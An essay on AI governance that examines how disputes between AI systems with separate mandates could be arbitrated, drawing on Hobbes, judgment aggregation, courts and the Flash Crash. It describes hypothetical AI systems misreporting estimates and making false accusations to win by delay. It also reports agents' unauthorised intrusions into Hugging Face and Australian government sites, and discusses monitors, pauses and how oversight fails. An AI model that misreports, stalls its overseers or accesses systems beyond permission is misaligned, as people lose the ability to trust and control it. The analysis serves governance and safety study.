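# Who Settles Disputes Between Powerful AI Systems? The Arbitration Regress

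## Why divided AI authority needs a way to settle disputes

Under divided authority, several AI systems hold separate mandates so that none holds all the power. A mandate is the task and powers that people assign to one AI system, with the limits on both. One system might run a country's electricity grid while another watches for epidemics, each controlling only its own field. Writers on AI safety and governance have proposed versions of this for systems too capable for people to supervise closely. Several borrow openly from constitutional government, which separates legislatures, executives and courts so that nobody has to trust any one of them with everything.

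Mandates overlap, though, and two systems will eventually reach incompatible conclusions about the same matter, so someone will have to decide between them. An arbiter is any person, body or AI system that decides a dispute between mandated systems. The losing side can dispute the arbiter's ruling too, so each arbiter seems to need another above it (the arbitration regress). How much that matters depends on what the systems are disputing and who has control in the meantime.

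### What a second system adds

If power is divided among several AI systems instead of held by one, people do not have to get any single system right, as long as the systems do not all go wrong in the same way at the same time. Suppose a drastic action needs the approval of two AI systems from separate developers, and each system gives the wrong answer in 10 cases out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve a harmful action in only 1 case out of 100, so the pair can be fairly safe even if neither system is very trustworthy.

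The two systems will disagree in 18 cases out of 100 (one right and one wrong, which can happen in two ways, each with probability 0.9 × 0.1). If every disagreement counts as a refusal, the pair will block 19 out of 100 necessary actions, nearly twice as many as either system alone. An arbiter who always settled disagreements correctly would reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals to 1 in 100. An arbiter who tossed a coin would bring both back to 10 in 100, the same as a single system. The second system therefore improves overall accuracy only if disagreements are settled better than chance. These figures also assume that the systems make mistakes independently, which is generous, since developers who use similar data and methods will tend to produce systems with similar mistakes.

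### Who has proposed dividing authority

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which a growing pool of systems perform bounded tasks, including developing further services, in place of one general agent with its own goals. Because the services are separate products, their operators can have some propose answers, others criticise the proposals and others attack them as a test. Drexler argues that people could get trustworthy answers this way from services they do not individually trust, provided the services differ enough in knowledge and role that they do not collude.

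Drexler's composite systems answer questions, so if a critic objects to a proposed answer, people can discard it and ask again. They lose that option once a system has power over something in the world and a deadline, because doing nothing then has consequences too. Drexler expects competition to give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, and if he is right, many of the hardest disputes would never reach an AI arbiter. He still worries that services coupled together might develop agent-like behaviour that no one intended, and he calls for further study of how to avoid it.

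Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, come closer to proposing divided authority itself. They oppose the plan to build one dominant AI and give it the right top-level goal. If people will be able to constrain such a system, they argue, people should use that ability to set up many systems under checks and balances instead, with different owners and different ends. They borrow Karl Popper's point that political thought advanced when political thinkers stopped asking who should rule and began to ask whether there must be a single ruler. Their approach is attractive because nobody has to settle what humanity wants before the technology arrives. As evidence that it can work, they point to large institutions such as companies and states, which they regard as superintelligences that civilisation has already accommodated. This precedent is a little weaker than it looks,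 because it already includes arbiters, in the form of courts that hear companies' disputes and officers who carry out the judgments.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, follows the same line of thought and takes the United States Constitution as its model. The founders mainly wanted to avoid tyranny, not to find an ideal ruler, so they gave each official the least power the job required and set institutions against one another. The chapter accepts that this makes the system slower ("Friction is a feature, not a bug"). It also favours an architecture in which participants pursue their own goals and cooperate where it suits them, without ever having to agree on any one thing.

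That last idea solves the problem in a great many cases, because most goods can be divided and parties who dislike a deal can usually walk away. But some things can be in only one state at a time. A power line is live or dead for everyone connected to it, whether or not they agreed. In such cases there may be no option that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, and then voluntary cooperation can't settle the dispute.

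A more recent version comes from legal and policy scholarship. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats the most consequential AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes a federal structure to keep the four in balance. It would allocate authority separately in each domain, such as health or energy, so that "no single actor can become the final arbiter everywhere at once". The scheme counts AI as one actor, so it does not divide power among several AI systems, but its wording still leaves room for a final arbiter within each domain. A dispute that falls between health and energy could then end with two final arbiters and opposite rulings. The paper also warns of committees that multiply while decisions stall, and it asks for lean central bodies with high authority, which could fairly be described as powerful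 arbiters themselves.

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) considers, without proposing it, what happens if developers train or copy many generally intelligent systems that then work together much as people do. The members of such a collective are similar, and any of them could fill any role, whereas Drexler's services differ because developers trained them for different tasks. Ngo thinks the members' differing goals might make the collective less single-minded than one equally capable system, but that competition among them might also push it towards dangerous behaviour. He finds it unclear whether a collective or a single system would be preferable if both were trained the same way.

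An AI translation service cannot run a power grid, so its training already sets most of the limits on its role. A general system could run the grid, so the limits on its role have to come from its mandate, which is a rule about what it may do. The more general the systems, the more the boundaries between them depend on rules, which people and systems can interpret in more than one way.

### A fictional case

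This fictional case uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A disease-control system detects signs that a dangerous pathogen may have escaped from a laboratory. It requests that the district's power be cut within ten minutes, to stop the ventilation fans and trains that could spread the pathogen. If the pathogen has escaped and the power stays on, 1,000 people will die. Cutting the power in time would save all of them, but the outage would kill 30 hospital patients whether or not the pathogen has escaped. The grid system, which controls the switches, refuses the request.

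If the probability of a release is *p*, leaving the power on causes 1,000 × *p* expected deaths, and cutting it causes 30. Cutting the power therefore minimizes expected deaths whenever *p* exceeds 3%. The disease-control system puts *p* at 20%, which means 200 expected deaths if the power stays on, so it favors cutting. The grid system puts *p* at 2%, which means 20 expected deaths, so it favors leaving the power on. Both calculations are correct, so the two systems can deadlock with ten minutes left even if neither has malfunctioned or has bad intent.

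### Four kinds of dispute

This is a dispute over facts. Both systems accept the 3% threshold and disagree only about *p*, so better evidence, such as a second sensor reading or the laboratory's door records, could in principle settle it. But that evidence is hard to get in ten minutes. Averaging the two estimates would be faster, but it would hand the decision to the disease-control system, even though it looks like a fair compromise. The average of 20% and 2% is 11%, so the lines go down. Because no estimate can fall below zero, any figure above 6% from the disease-control system puts the average above 3%, whatever the grid system reports.

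Now suppose both systems put *p* at 20%, but their mandates conflict. The disease-control system's mandate allows any measure necessary to contain a release. The grid system's mandate gives it sole control of switching and forbids it to disconnect a hospital. Each system is following its instructions as written. Laboratory data can't settle whose mandate covers the case, so somebody has to interpret the two texts or ask the people who wrote them. An arbiter might find that cutting the power would save far more lives than it would take, but that the disease-control system still has no right to demand it. Human courts reach conclusions of that form fairly often, and people have reasons for wanting them to, since a body that may exceed its powers whenever the benefits outweigh the harms does not really have limits.

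The two systems can also disagree because their goals conflict, even if they agree that *p* is 5% and nobody questions the right of one to request or of the other to refuse. The disease-control system is built to minimise expected deaths. It expects 50 deaths with the power on and 30 with it off, so it favours cutting the power. The grid system is built to count a death that its own switching causes as twice as bad as a death it fails to prevent, so it compares 50 with 60 and leaves the power on. In general, if it multiplies the deaths it causes by a weight *w*, its threshold for cutting the power rises from 3% to 3*w*%. With a weight of 2 the threshold is 6%, and the two systems will disagree at every probability between 3% and 6%, however much evidence they share. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether causing a death is worse than allowing one. An arbiter in this case has to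 rank values, and it is much harder to say what would count as a wrong ruling.

The fourth possibility is an alleged breach. The grid system claims that the disease-control system's internal estimate was 2% but that it reported 20% to get its way, breaking a rule in its mandate that requires honest reports. The dispute is now about past conduct, and an investigator would want logs, test results and perhaps a look inside the model. A finding of breach might justify stripping the disease-control system of its powers, but it wouldn't settle whether to cut the lines, because a system with a record of false reports can still be right about this release. Even a false accusation can help the grid system, because if the arbiter stops to investigate, the ten minutes run out with the power still on, as the grid system wanted.

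Real disputes would mix these kinds of disagreement. A gap between 20% and 2% is wide enough to raise suspicions of dishonesty, and a system about to lose on the facts could claim that the dispute is about mandate. The kind of dispute affects who should judge it. An epidemiologist is a sensible choice to judge the evidence but a poor one to interpret a legal text, and an even worse one to decide how a society should weigh deaths it causes against deaths it allows.

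### Deciding and enforcing

Suppose an arbiter rules in the sixth minute that the lines must be shut off. The ruling alone does not shut them off, because the grid system controls the switches. Enforcing a decision, which means making the parties act on it, is a separate power from deciding which side prevails, and a different body can hold it. Here enforcement might take an engineer with a manual breaker at the substation, or a credential that overrides the grid system's controls. Either has to work in the four minutes left.

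How much enforcement a ruling needs depends on which system controls the equipment in dispute. A ruling for the grid system would need almost none, because it would only confirm what is already happening. If the designers had given the disease-control system its own breaker, the lines would already be down, and the grid system would need an enforced ruling to get them back on. Whoever designs the controls therefore decides in advance which system wins any dispute that ends without an enforceable ruling.

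A credential that lets an enforcer override the grid system after a ruling also lets it do so without one. An enforcer that answers to no arbiter therefore controls the grid, whereas an arbiter with no way to enforce its rulings may be harmless and useless.

Peterson and colleagues write that the only limits on an AI at large will be the mechanisms other systems use to hold interactions to agreed rules, and that those mechanisms are only as good as the security of the computers they run on. For defence against attacks with advanced nanotechnology, they sketch a network of automated watchers that also watch each other. Together the watchers would hold an effective monopoly of force and take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned. The watchers would therefore do the enforcing, but something would still have to determine that a particular watcher had malfunctioned.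 In the power-line case, each system could report that the other had.

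## The regress argument, premise by premise

When two AI systems each report that the other has malfunctioned, someone has to decide which report to act on. The losing system can then make the same complaint about whoever decided. Thomas Hobbes considered this problem for human governments in *Leviathan* (1651) and concluded that only giving one ruler all the power could end it. Most of his argument carries over to AI systems, which is a problem for anyone who wants to divide authority among them.

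### Hobbes on the judge above the sovereign

Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the opinion that the power to govern was divided among the King, the Lords and the Commons. He proposed that people agree with one another to obey a single sovereign, either one person or an assembly, and to accept its judgment in place of their own.

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues against giving a king power on conditions. If some subjects accuse the king of breaking the conditions and others deny it, "there is in this case no judge to decide the controversy", and the two sides go back to fighting.

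Adding a judge only moves the problem to the judge. Hobbes argues in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* that if the law stands above the sovereign, somebody must be able to find that the sovereign broke it and to punish him, and that somebody is then the real sovereign. If the law binds the new sovereign too, there has to be a third to punish the second, "and so continually without end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* presents this as a dilemma. If the higher authority has limits, people can challenge it for overstepping them, and a still higher authority must judge the challenge. If it has no limits, it is an absolute sovereign, which is what Hobbes argued for.

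If this argument works, sovereignty must be unlimited. Hobbes argues separately that it must also be undivided, because the powers of government are useless without one another. A ruler who keeps the courts but gives away the army can't enforce the courts' judgments, and a ruler who can't raise money can't pay an army. In chapter 29 he describes a state in which an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and new laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He considers this three factions rather than one government. The arrangement looks a lot like a set of AI systems with separate mandates.

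In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes allows a sovereign to delegate. He separates the right to rule from its exercise, so a king who cannot or will not judge cases can leave them to others. By that standard, a government that gives separate mandates to several AI systems has not divided its sovereignty as long as it can revoke the mandates. Hobbes's argument against division applies once the government can't revoke them, or can't do so quickly enough to matter.

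### How an assembly can be one judge

It is odd that Hobbes allows an assembly to be sovereign, because he also observes that an assembly, unlike a king, can disagree with itself badly enough to start a civil war. Several judges sitting together need something to make them act as a single judge.

*The Problem of the Unity of the Representative Assembly In Hobbes's Leviathan* sets out three claims that seem to contradict each other. A crowd becomes one body only through a single representative who speaks for it. An assembly can be that representative. But an assembly is also a crowd. It therefore needs its own representative, and if that representative is another assembly, that assembly needs one too. The regress stops only at a representative that is already unified, which an assembly is not. Since the assembly can act only through that representative, the representative seems to make all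 the decisions.

For Hobbes, a majority vote can't automatically turn a crowd into one body, even though he treats the voice of the greater number as the voice of all. If it could, the population would have been one body before it had a sovereign. It could then have made a conditional bargain with its king and judged for itself whether he kept it, which is roughly what Parliament's supporters claimed. The paper's solution is that a decision procedure can itself be the representative if it meets certain criteria.

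The outcome of a case before a panel of AI arbiters can depend on the procedure the panel uses. Suppose the panel should cut the power only if the probability of a release is above 3% and the disease-control system has the right to demand a cut. Three arbiters vote as follows.

| Arbiter | Is the probability above 3%? | Does the system have the right? | Cut the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
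| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel cuts the power if it votes on the two conditions, but leaves it on if it votes on the outcome. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all judges alike, treat all questions alike and always give a consistent verdict. Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure, and a system that expects to lose under the chosen one has a reason to dispute the choice.

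### The argument for AI systems

The AI version of the regress has six premises.

1. The mandates of separate AI systems will conflict in ways that their text does not settle.
2. A decision on each such conflict has to come in time.
3. No party may judge its own case.
4. So a third party able to understand the case must decide it.
5. That arbiter can err or exceed its powers.
6. No arbiter may be both final and unchecked.

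The first premise is hard to avoid, because drafters can't foresee everything. Hobbes thought no state could have enough rules to cover all that people do. Ranking the mandates, so that the grid system prevails on anything to do with switching, for example, may not settle every conflict. Ten systems make 45 pairs that could conflict, and two systems can also disagree about whether the ranking covers a case. The argument needs only one serious conflict that the drafters fail to prevent.

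Some disputes need a decision much faster than others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people will struggle to oversee AI agents in real time when the agents act and interact at superhuman speed. People can review a decision later if they can still undo it. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review is not enough when an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk. Its examples of consequential actions include payments and emails to outsiders. It recommends control software that works out which of an agent's planned actions depend on a disputed one, holds those, and lets the rest go ahead. In the power-line case, the disease-control system could keep warning hospitals while its request was pending. The request can't wait longer than ten minutes, because after that a decision to cut the power has the same effect as a refusal. But a dispute over which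 system should manage next year's vaccine stocks could wait for a parliament, so the second premise is false for some disputes.

The third premise, that no party should judge its own case, is familiar from human law and sport. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies it to AI developers: the organisation that builds or uses a system cannot be the only one to decide whether it is safe enough, just as "in football, nobody calls their own fouls." A party to a dispute may well be right, but if each system may judge its own case, the system that controls the switches wins whether it is right or not.

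The fourth premise doesn't quite follow from the first three. A coin toss is impartial and instant, but it would cancel the benefit of having a second system, so the arbiter also has to understand the case. This leads people towards AI arbiters, because few humans could compare a model of an epidemic with a model of a power grid in ten minutes.

An AI arbiter is another AI system that can go wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a component that learns from a responsible person's past decisions when to restrain an AI agent, and it concedes that this raises Juvenal's question of who guards the guards. The component may refuse an action, narrow it or require further approval, but only the person can give that approval. This protects people from the component wrongly approving an action, but in the power-line case, wrongly blocking one could kill 1,000 people.

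The last premise is a value judgment. People divide authority because they don't want anyone to have the last word without a check, and an unchecked arbiter would undo the division. Giving the arbiter several independent checks may not work, for a reason Rost (2026) gives in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Legislators can question a central bank, courts can review its decisions and the public can read its reports, so if one check fails, another may still work. Rost argues that if an authority is far more capable than the people around it, the checks begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to tell whether its decisions are good. Rost considers a single superintelligent authority with limited powers, not disputes between several AI systems, but the same worry applies to an arbiter above them.

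### Why only a chain, a circle or a breach remains

The first four premises imply that any urgent dispute the mandates leave open needs an arbiter, A. A can go wrong and must not be both final and unchecked, so some body B must be able to overturn A's rulings or hold A to account. B can't be A, because A would then be judging its own case. But B decides whether A went wrong, so B is also an arbiter and needs another body, C, to check it.

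If there is always a new body above the last, the chain is endless. If some body higher up answers to one lower down, the arrangement is a circle. If the sequence simply stops, whoever is at the top is final and unchecked, which breaches the sixth premise. (Philosophers face the same choice about beliefs, where each reason seems to need another reason behind it.)

Nobody can build infinitely many courts. If there are finitely many bodies and each answers to another, following the chain upwards eventually leads back to a body already passed. Real institutions can therefore form a circle or have an unchecked body at the top, but they can't form an endless chain. A deadline also rules out long finite chains. If each arbiter takes two minutes, the power-line dispute can pass through only five of them in its ten minutes. An endless chain could finish in that time only if the levels kept getting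 faster, for example if each took half as long as the level below (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10).

A circle may also conflict with the third premise. If A reviews B and B reviews A, B can threaten to rule against A unless A rules for B, so A has a stake in its own ruling.

Losers often accept a ruling, so many disputes never reach the top. The conclusion applies only to disputes in which the loser rejects the ruling.

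### The version already in print

Yooin Song, an independent researcher in Seoul, states a version of the problem explicitly for AI systems in *The Many Kings Problem* (2026). Song imagines a population of AI agents that share energy, computing power and storage under fixed rules. One cluster of agents correctly concludes that everyone's survival depends on its current task, so it jumps the queue and takes more than its share. The override averts a catastrophe, but it leaves open who may declare such an emergency, who reviews the claim afterwards, what precedent it sets, and at what point challenges end.

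Song argues that more capable systems will not find these questions easier, because evidence alone can't settle them. Better reasoners will produce better arguments for rival answers and hold out longer. Song supports this with List and Pettit's theorem, which rules out a perfect method for combining the systems' judgments. Song calls the missing ability "legitimacy closure", meaning an order's capacity to end disputes about who has authority without unacceptable losses.

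Song draws a reassuring conclusion from this, that AI systems that cannot agree on who decides cannot agree to dispose of humanity either. That seems too quick, because one system can do a lot of harm without anyone's agreement, much as the cluster in Song's example takes extra resources without permission. Deadlock can also cause harm. If the two systems in the power-line case never agree, the power stays on, and that could be the wrong choice. Song also concedes that developers could remove the disagreement by merging systems or copying one into another, and that today's concentration of AI development makes this feasible.

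Song develops the argument at some length but published it independently as version 1.0, so journal reviewers have not examined it.

### Three separate regresses

Song's questions are mostly about who has the right to decide. A losing system can also dispute whether the decision was correct, or accept it but not obey, and each of these starts its own regress.

Suppose an arbiter rules in the sixth minute that the probability of a release is 4%, so the grid system must cut the power. The grid system replies that the arbiter misread a sensor. Somebody has to correct the arbiter's mistakes, but the corrector can be mistaken too, and this is called the error regress. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint on testing AI systems, Mahran (2026) argues more generally that certifying an evaluator's limits would take a sharper evaluator, which would face the same problem.

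Now suppose that the arbiter never makes mistakes and that both systems know it. The grid system can accept the 4% and still object that this arbiter's charter covers epidemics, whereas disconnecting a hospital is a matter for the energy arbiter, which has ruled the other way. Another body must then decide which arbiter has jurisdiction, and a system can question that body's right to decide as well. This is the jurisdiction regress. The arbiter's infallibility doesn't stop it, because knowing the answer does not give anyone the authority to impose it. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Hobbes saw a dispute of this kind between church and state. The church claimed the right to say what was sin, and so in effect what was law, but the state also claimed the right to say what was law, so every subject had two masters who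 expected obedience.

Finally, suppose the grid system accepts that the ruling is correct and that the arbiter was entitled to make it, but leaves the power on anyway. As Hobbes wrote of promises, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". An engineer at the substation could use the manual breaker. But the enforcement regress then begins, because someone has to make sure the engineer uses it when, and only when, the arbiter orders it, and someone else has to make sure of that person. Hobbes thought that command of the army was enough to make its holder sovereign, regardless of anyone's title. Oversight of AI laboratories today has made little progress on this problem. At most of them, according to *Who Can Say No?*, an outsider who objects to a decision can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

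A perfect enforcer would not prevent mistaken rulings or settle jurisdiction. An automatic breaker that executed any ruling carrying an arbiter's digital signature would execute mistaken rulings as reliably as correct ones. If the epidemic arbiter and the energy arbiter both held valid keys and issued conflicting rulings, the breaker would switch the power off and on as each ruling came in. Naming a single arbiter in a founding document would settle jurisdiction, at least until someone disputed the document's meaning. But that arbiter could still be wrong, and the grid system could still ignore its rulings.

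### Whether the argument proves too much

Many countries have divided powers and have not collapsed, so if Hobbes's argument shows that they must, something is wrong with it. According to lecture notes on *Leviathan* from Pomona College, Hobbes has shown at most that dividing the powers of the state could be fatal to it, not that it must be.

Hobbes expected an objection from experience. In chapter 20 he asks what kingdom has ever been free of civil war for long, and adds that even if people everywhere built their houses on sand, it would not follow that they ought to. His case was stronger in 1651 than it is now, because the United States constitution has lasted for more than two centuries, despite a civil war.

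His other defence is that states with limited rulers do have an absolute sovereign, but people look for it in the wrong place. On this view, the sovereigns in Sparta were the magistrates who could limit the kings' power, not the kings. But if the sovereign is whoever turns out to prevail, we learn very little from the claim that every state has one, because a designer needs to know before the dispute which system will win it.

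Hobbes's own solution also has a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lets subjects resist when their lives are in danger, and he holds that their duty to obey ends when the sovereign no longer protects them. If each subject judges whether the protection is adequate, everyone is again a judge in their own case, which the sovereign was meant to prevent. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". So an absolute sovereign doesn't end the regress either, and the argument supports concentrated power less than Hobbes believed.

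What remains is a narrower claim, that any government can face disputes its own rules do not settle.

 What matters then is how often such disputes arise and what happens when they do.

Human experience may be a poor guide to both. Suppose one dispute in a million reaches the top of the system with nobody able to settle it. A country that handles 10,000 disputes a year would face one such crisis a century, while a group of AI systems that handled 10,000 an hour would face one about every four days. Human crises also tend to leave weeks or months for negotiation. And the people involved have roughly similar abilities, so they can follow each other's arguments and notice a bluff. Rost calls this "cognitive comparability" and argues that theorists of government have taken it for granted because it has always held.

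### Which premise each way out denies

The premises can all hold only if the arbiters form a circle, so each proposed solution either accepts the circle or gives up a premise. The idea of an order without a final judge draws partly on replies to Hobbes, including those by Jean Hampton and Gregory Kavka.

| Way out | Premise it denies | What its supporters claim instead |
|---|---|---|
| Human courts have the last word | 2 and 6 | Only an interim order, a quick ruling that holds until a slower body reviews the case, has to come in time. A human court may be final. |
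| A higher AI has the last word | 6 | One arbiter may be final if people have good enough reasons to trust it. |
| The systems watch each other | 3, in part | A system may judge another system that also judges it, so a circle is acceptable. |
| A weak referee checks one step | 4 | The judge has to understand one small step, not the whole case. |
| Larger juries and repeated appeals | 5, in practice | Errors can become rare enough to tolerate. |
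| The right to leave | 2 | Parties that can separate do not need a decision that binds them both. |
| Rules fixed in advance | 1 | The text can settle conflicts, with a default rule for cases that nobody foresaw. |
| Bargains between the systems | 4 | The parties can settle the dispute themselves. |
| Order without a final judge | 4 | Parties can keep to a rule because doing so is their best choice while the others keep to it. |

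## Human courts as the final judge

The simplest way to end the regress is to let a human court make the final decision. This gives up the premise that no arbiter may be both final and unchecked, but countries with a supreme court already accept an arbiter that is close to being both. A human court would also have to understand the case and rule in time, and both are difficult when the parties are AI systems.

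### Legitimacy and control of the hardware

A final court doesn't have to be right every time. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the US Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final. He thought a higher court, if there were one, would reverse many of its rulings.

People accept a human court's final say because they think the court has the right to decide, which is what legitimacy means here. A constitution or a statute gives human judges their powers, a government appoints them by a known procedure, and they usually have to give reasons for their rulings. A legislature that dislikes a ruling can change the law for later cases or, if the ruling rests on the constitution, try to amend it. So the court has the final say in the dispute before it, but other people keep some power over its later decisions.

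A parliament could give an AI arbiter the same powers by law. But those powers would come from parliament, and if someone complained that the arbiter had exceeded them, people would probably want humans to hear the complaint. Legitimacy matters most when the systems' goals conflict. Better forecasting can't determine whether a death that the grid system causes should count twice as much as one it fails to prevent. The people who have to live with the answer have a better claim to choose it than a system that forecasts well.

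People also control the hardware, at least for now. They own the data centres, the chips and the power stations, so if an AI system ignores a ruling, somebody can go to the data centre and switch the system off. A human court can therefore enforce its rulings without the losing system's cooperation.

In the power-line case, though, the grid system controls the electricity, possibly including the supply to its own data centre. If nobody can run the grid without it, switching it off might cause the blackout that the court wanted to prevent. People stay in control only if they keep manual breakers and engineers who can use them, and both look like a waste of money as long as the system works well.

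### Ten minutes

The disease-control system needs an answer within ten minutes. Emergency arbitration, a private procedure for parties who can't wait for a full tribunal, takes days. An emergency arbitrator has 15 days from receiving the file to decide under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, and five under the rules of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce.

Courts can move faster than that. In many countries a duty judge takes urgent applications by telephone at night and can grant an order within hours, sometimes after hearing only one side. But even one hour is six times the ten minutes available. Hiring more judges would shorten the queue, but it would not help one judge understand an epidemic model and a grid model in that time.

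Businesses that run fast automated systems already complain that human review is too slow. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM), the engineer Rahul Chandel writes that fraud-detection systems flag threats in milliseconds while human compliance approvals take days. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement. He wants software to enforce rules that people have written in advance. When a reader objected that this would leave the system policing itself, he replied that in high-stakes cases the system should halt and pass the matter to a person. In the power-line case, halting means leaving the power on, so the grid system would win every dispute that reached a person too late.

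A court also can't start on a dispute until somebody notices it. In the power-line case, the two systems object to each other at once, but an alleged breach can stay hidden for weeks. Two incidents in 2026 give an idea of how long.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the first, its agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, it concluded that the two were probably connected.

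The other delay was longer. OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June and for its own response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An agent got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks later. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency's staff first saw the email the next day. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

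These delays were in noticing and reporting, and a court would have added more time. The agents had finished what they were doing long before anyone could have asked a judge to stop them.

### What the court can know

An early warning isn't always enough. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff investigated, and the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. They had time to act on the alert but misjudged how much it mattered. A court could make the same mistake for several reasons, and extra time would address only some of them.

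More time helps when the evidence exists but the court doesn't have it yet. For example, the laboratory's door records might show that nobody entered the room where the pathogen was stored, and a judge with a week to spare could order the laboratory to hand them over.

It helps less if all the evidence comes from the parties. Suppose the court starts with the grid system's estimate, a 2% probability of a release, and then learns that the disease-control system's alarm has gone off. If the alarm sounds in 90% of real releases and in 10% of cases without one, the probability rises to about 16% (0.018 ÷ 0.116), well above the 3% threshold for cutting the power. But if the disease-control system would sound the alarm whatever it detected, the probability stays at 2%. The right ruling therefore depends on how far the court can trust that system. With these numbers, the court should order the cut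 unless it thinks the false-alarm rate is above about 59%, so even a fairly untrustworthy system could win the ruling.

A party can also influence a ruling by choosing what outsiders examine. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what its agents had done. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alert of 27 June. OpenAI disclosed the alert itself, but a court that relied on the outside analysis alone might not have learned of it. The remedy is independent access, such as sensors that neither system controls, and somebody has to install them before the dispute begins.

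Finally, a court may have all the evidence and still not be able to follow the reasoning. A judge could read the epidemic model's entire output and still not know whether 20% is a sensible estimate. Human courts use expert witnesses for this, but the experts would need to understand the models. Rost's worry about cognitive comparability is relevant here, as are experiments in which weak judges hear debates between stronger AI systems. If nobody available can follow the reasoning, giving the court more time won't help.

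### A quick order and a slow review

Supporters of giving human courts the final say can concede that the courts are too slow and still keep them as the final judge. A machine or a duty officer could issue an interim order within minutes, which the court would later review and could overturn. Human courts already work this way with temporary injunctions. A judge roughly assesses how strong each side's case is and how much harm a mistake would do in either direction, then freezes the situation until a full hearing.

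Financial markets are a good example of this working at machine speed. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it. Their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that an automated program was selling about $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, into an already nervous market.

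At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings, adds that the selling program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. So the pause worked without anyone correcting the program or determining whether it was at fault.

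The pause covered only the E-Mini. At about 2:45 buyers also disappeared from the markets in many individual shares, and some trades went through at a penny or at $100,000 a share. After the market closed, people at the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers, agreed to cancel trades made at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 price. That covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to the CFTC and SEC.

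The fast safeguard could stop trading without anyone deciding who was right, because a five-second pause did very little harm. The people who met after the close had hours to decide, and they could still reverse the trades because a trade is an entry in a record. Even so, their review was rough, since a trader who had lost 61% on a sale got the shares back while one who had lost 59% had to bear the loss.

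In June 2010 the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares too. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the new rules required exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee did not call for an overhaul of the five-second pause, which it thought had worked well that day but might be too short after major news. The right length depends on how long people need to understand what is happening, and designers have to guess that in advance.

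AI developers have also begun to use automatic pauses. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that under OpenAI's new procedures, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. An automatic pause suits a training run because the company can restart the run later, and a mistaken pause mostly wastes time and money. A 30-minute delay would still be too long in the power-line case.

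### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a society of AI agents built on this combination. The agents belong to many owners and trade with one another. They write and vote on their own working rules as smart contracts (programs on a public blockchain that carry out their terms automatically). Ordinary software does the work within those rules, and humans judge what happens. Each agent's human owner is responsible for it and loses money if it misbehaves.

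The human branch is an Override Panel with at least five members. It can freeze or unfreeze operations, amend the constitution and order sanctions, but it can't write the agents' working rules or carry out tasks itself. Nobody with a stake in a participating agent may sit on a case, and two thirds of the panel can take away a member's deposit for misconduct.

The first response is automatic and doesn't need the panel. Software called the Guardian compares each agent's behaviour with that agent's usual pattern, using two separate scoring methods. If the behaviour looks abnormal, the Guardian freezes the task and refers it to the panel. Humans set the threshold for a freeze, so the agents can't vote to loosen it.

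This arrangement is sensible for most commercial work, where a frozen task can wait, but it would be less reassuring in the power-line case. A request to black out a whole district is abnormal, and so is a laboratory leak. A safeguard that freezes unusual behaviour would therefore tend to block emergency measures in real emergencies as well as false ones.

The panel also judges a record that it does not produce. Ruan and Zhang deliberately separate evidence collection from judging, and each agent must commit to a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates its work. The fingerprint makes later changes to the log detectable, but it can't reveal what the log omitted. Their security guarantees therefore depend on the logging software recording everything faithfully.

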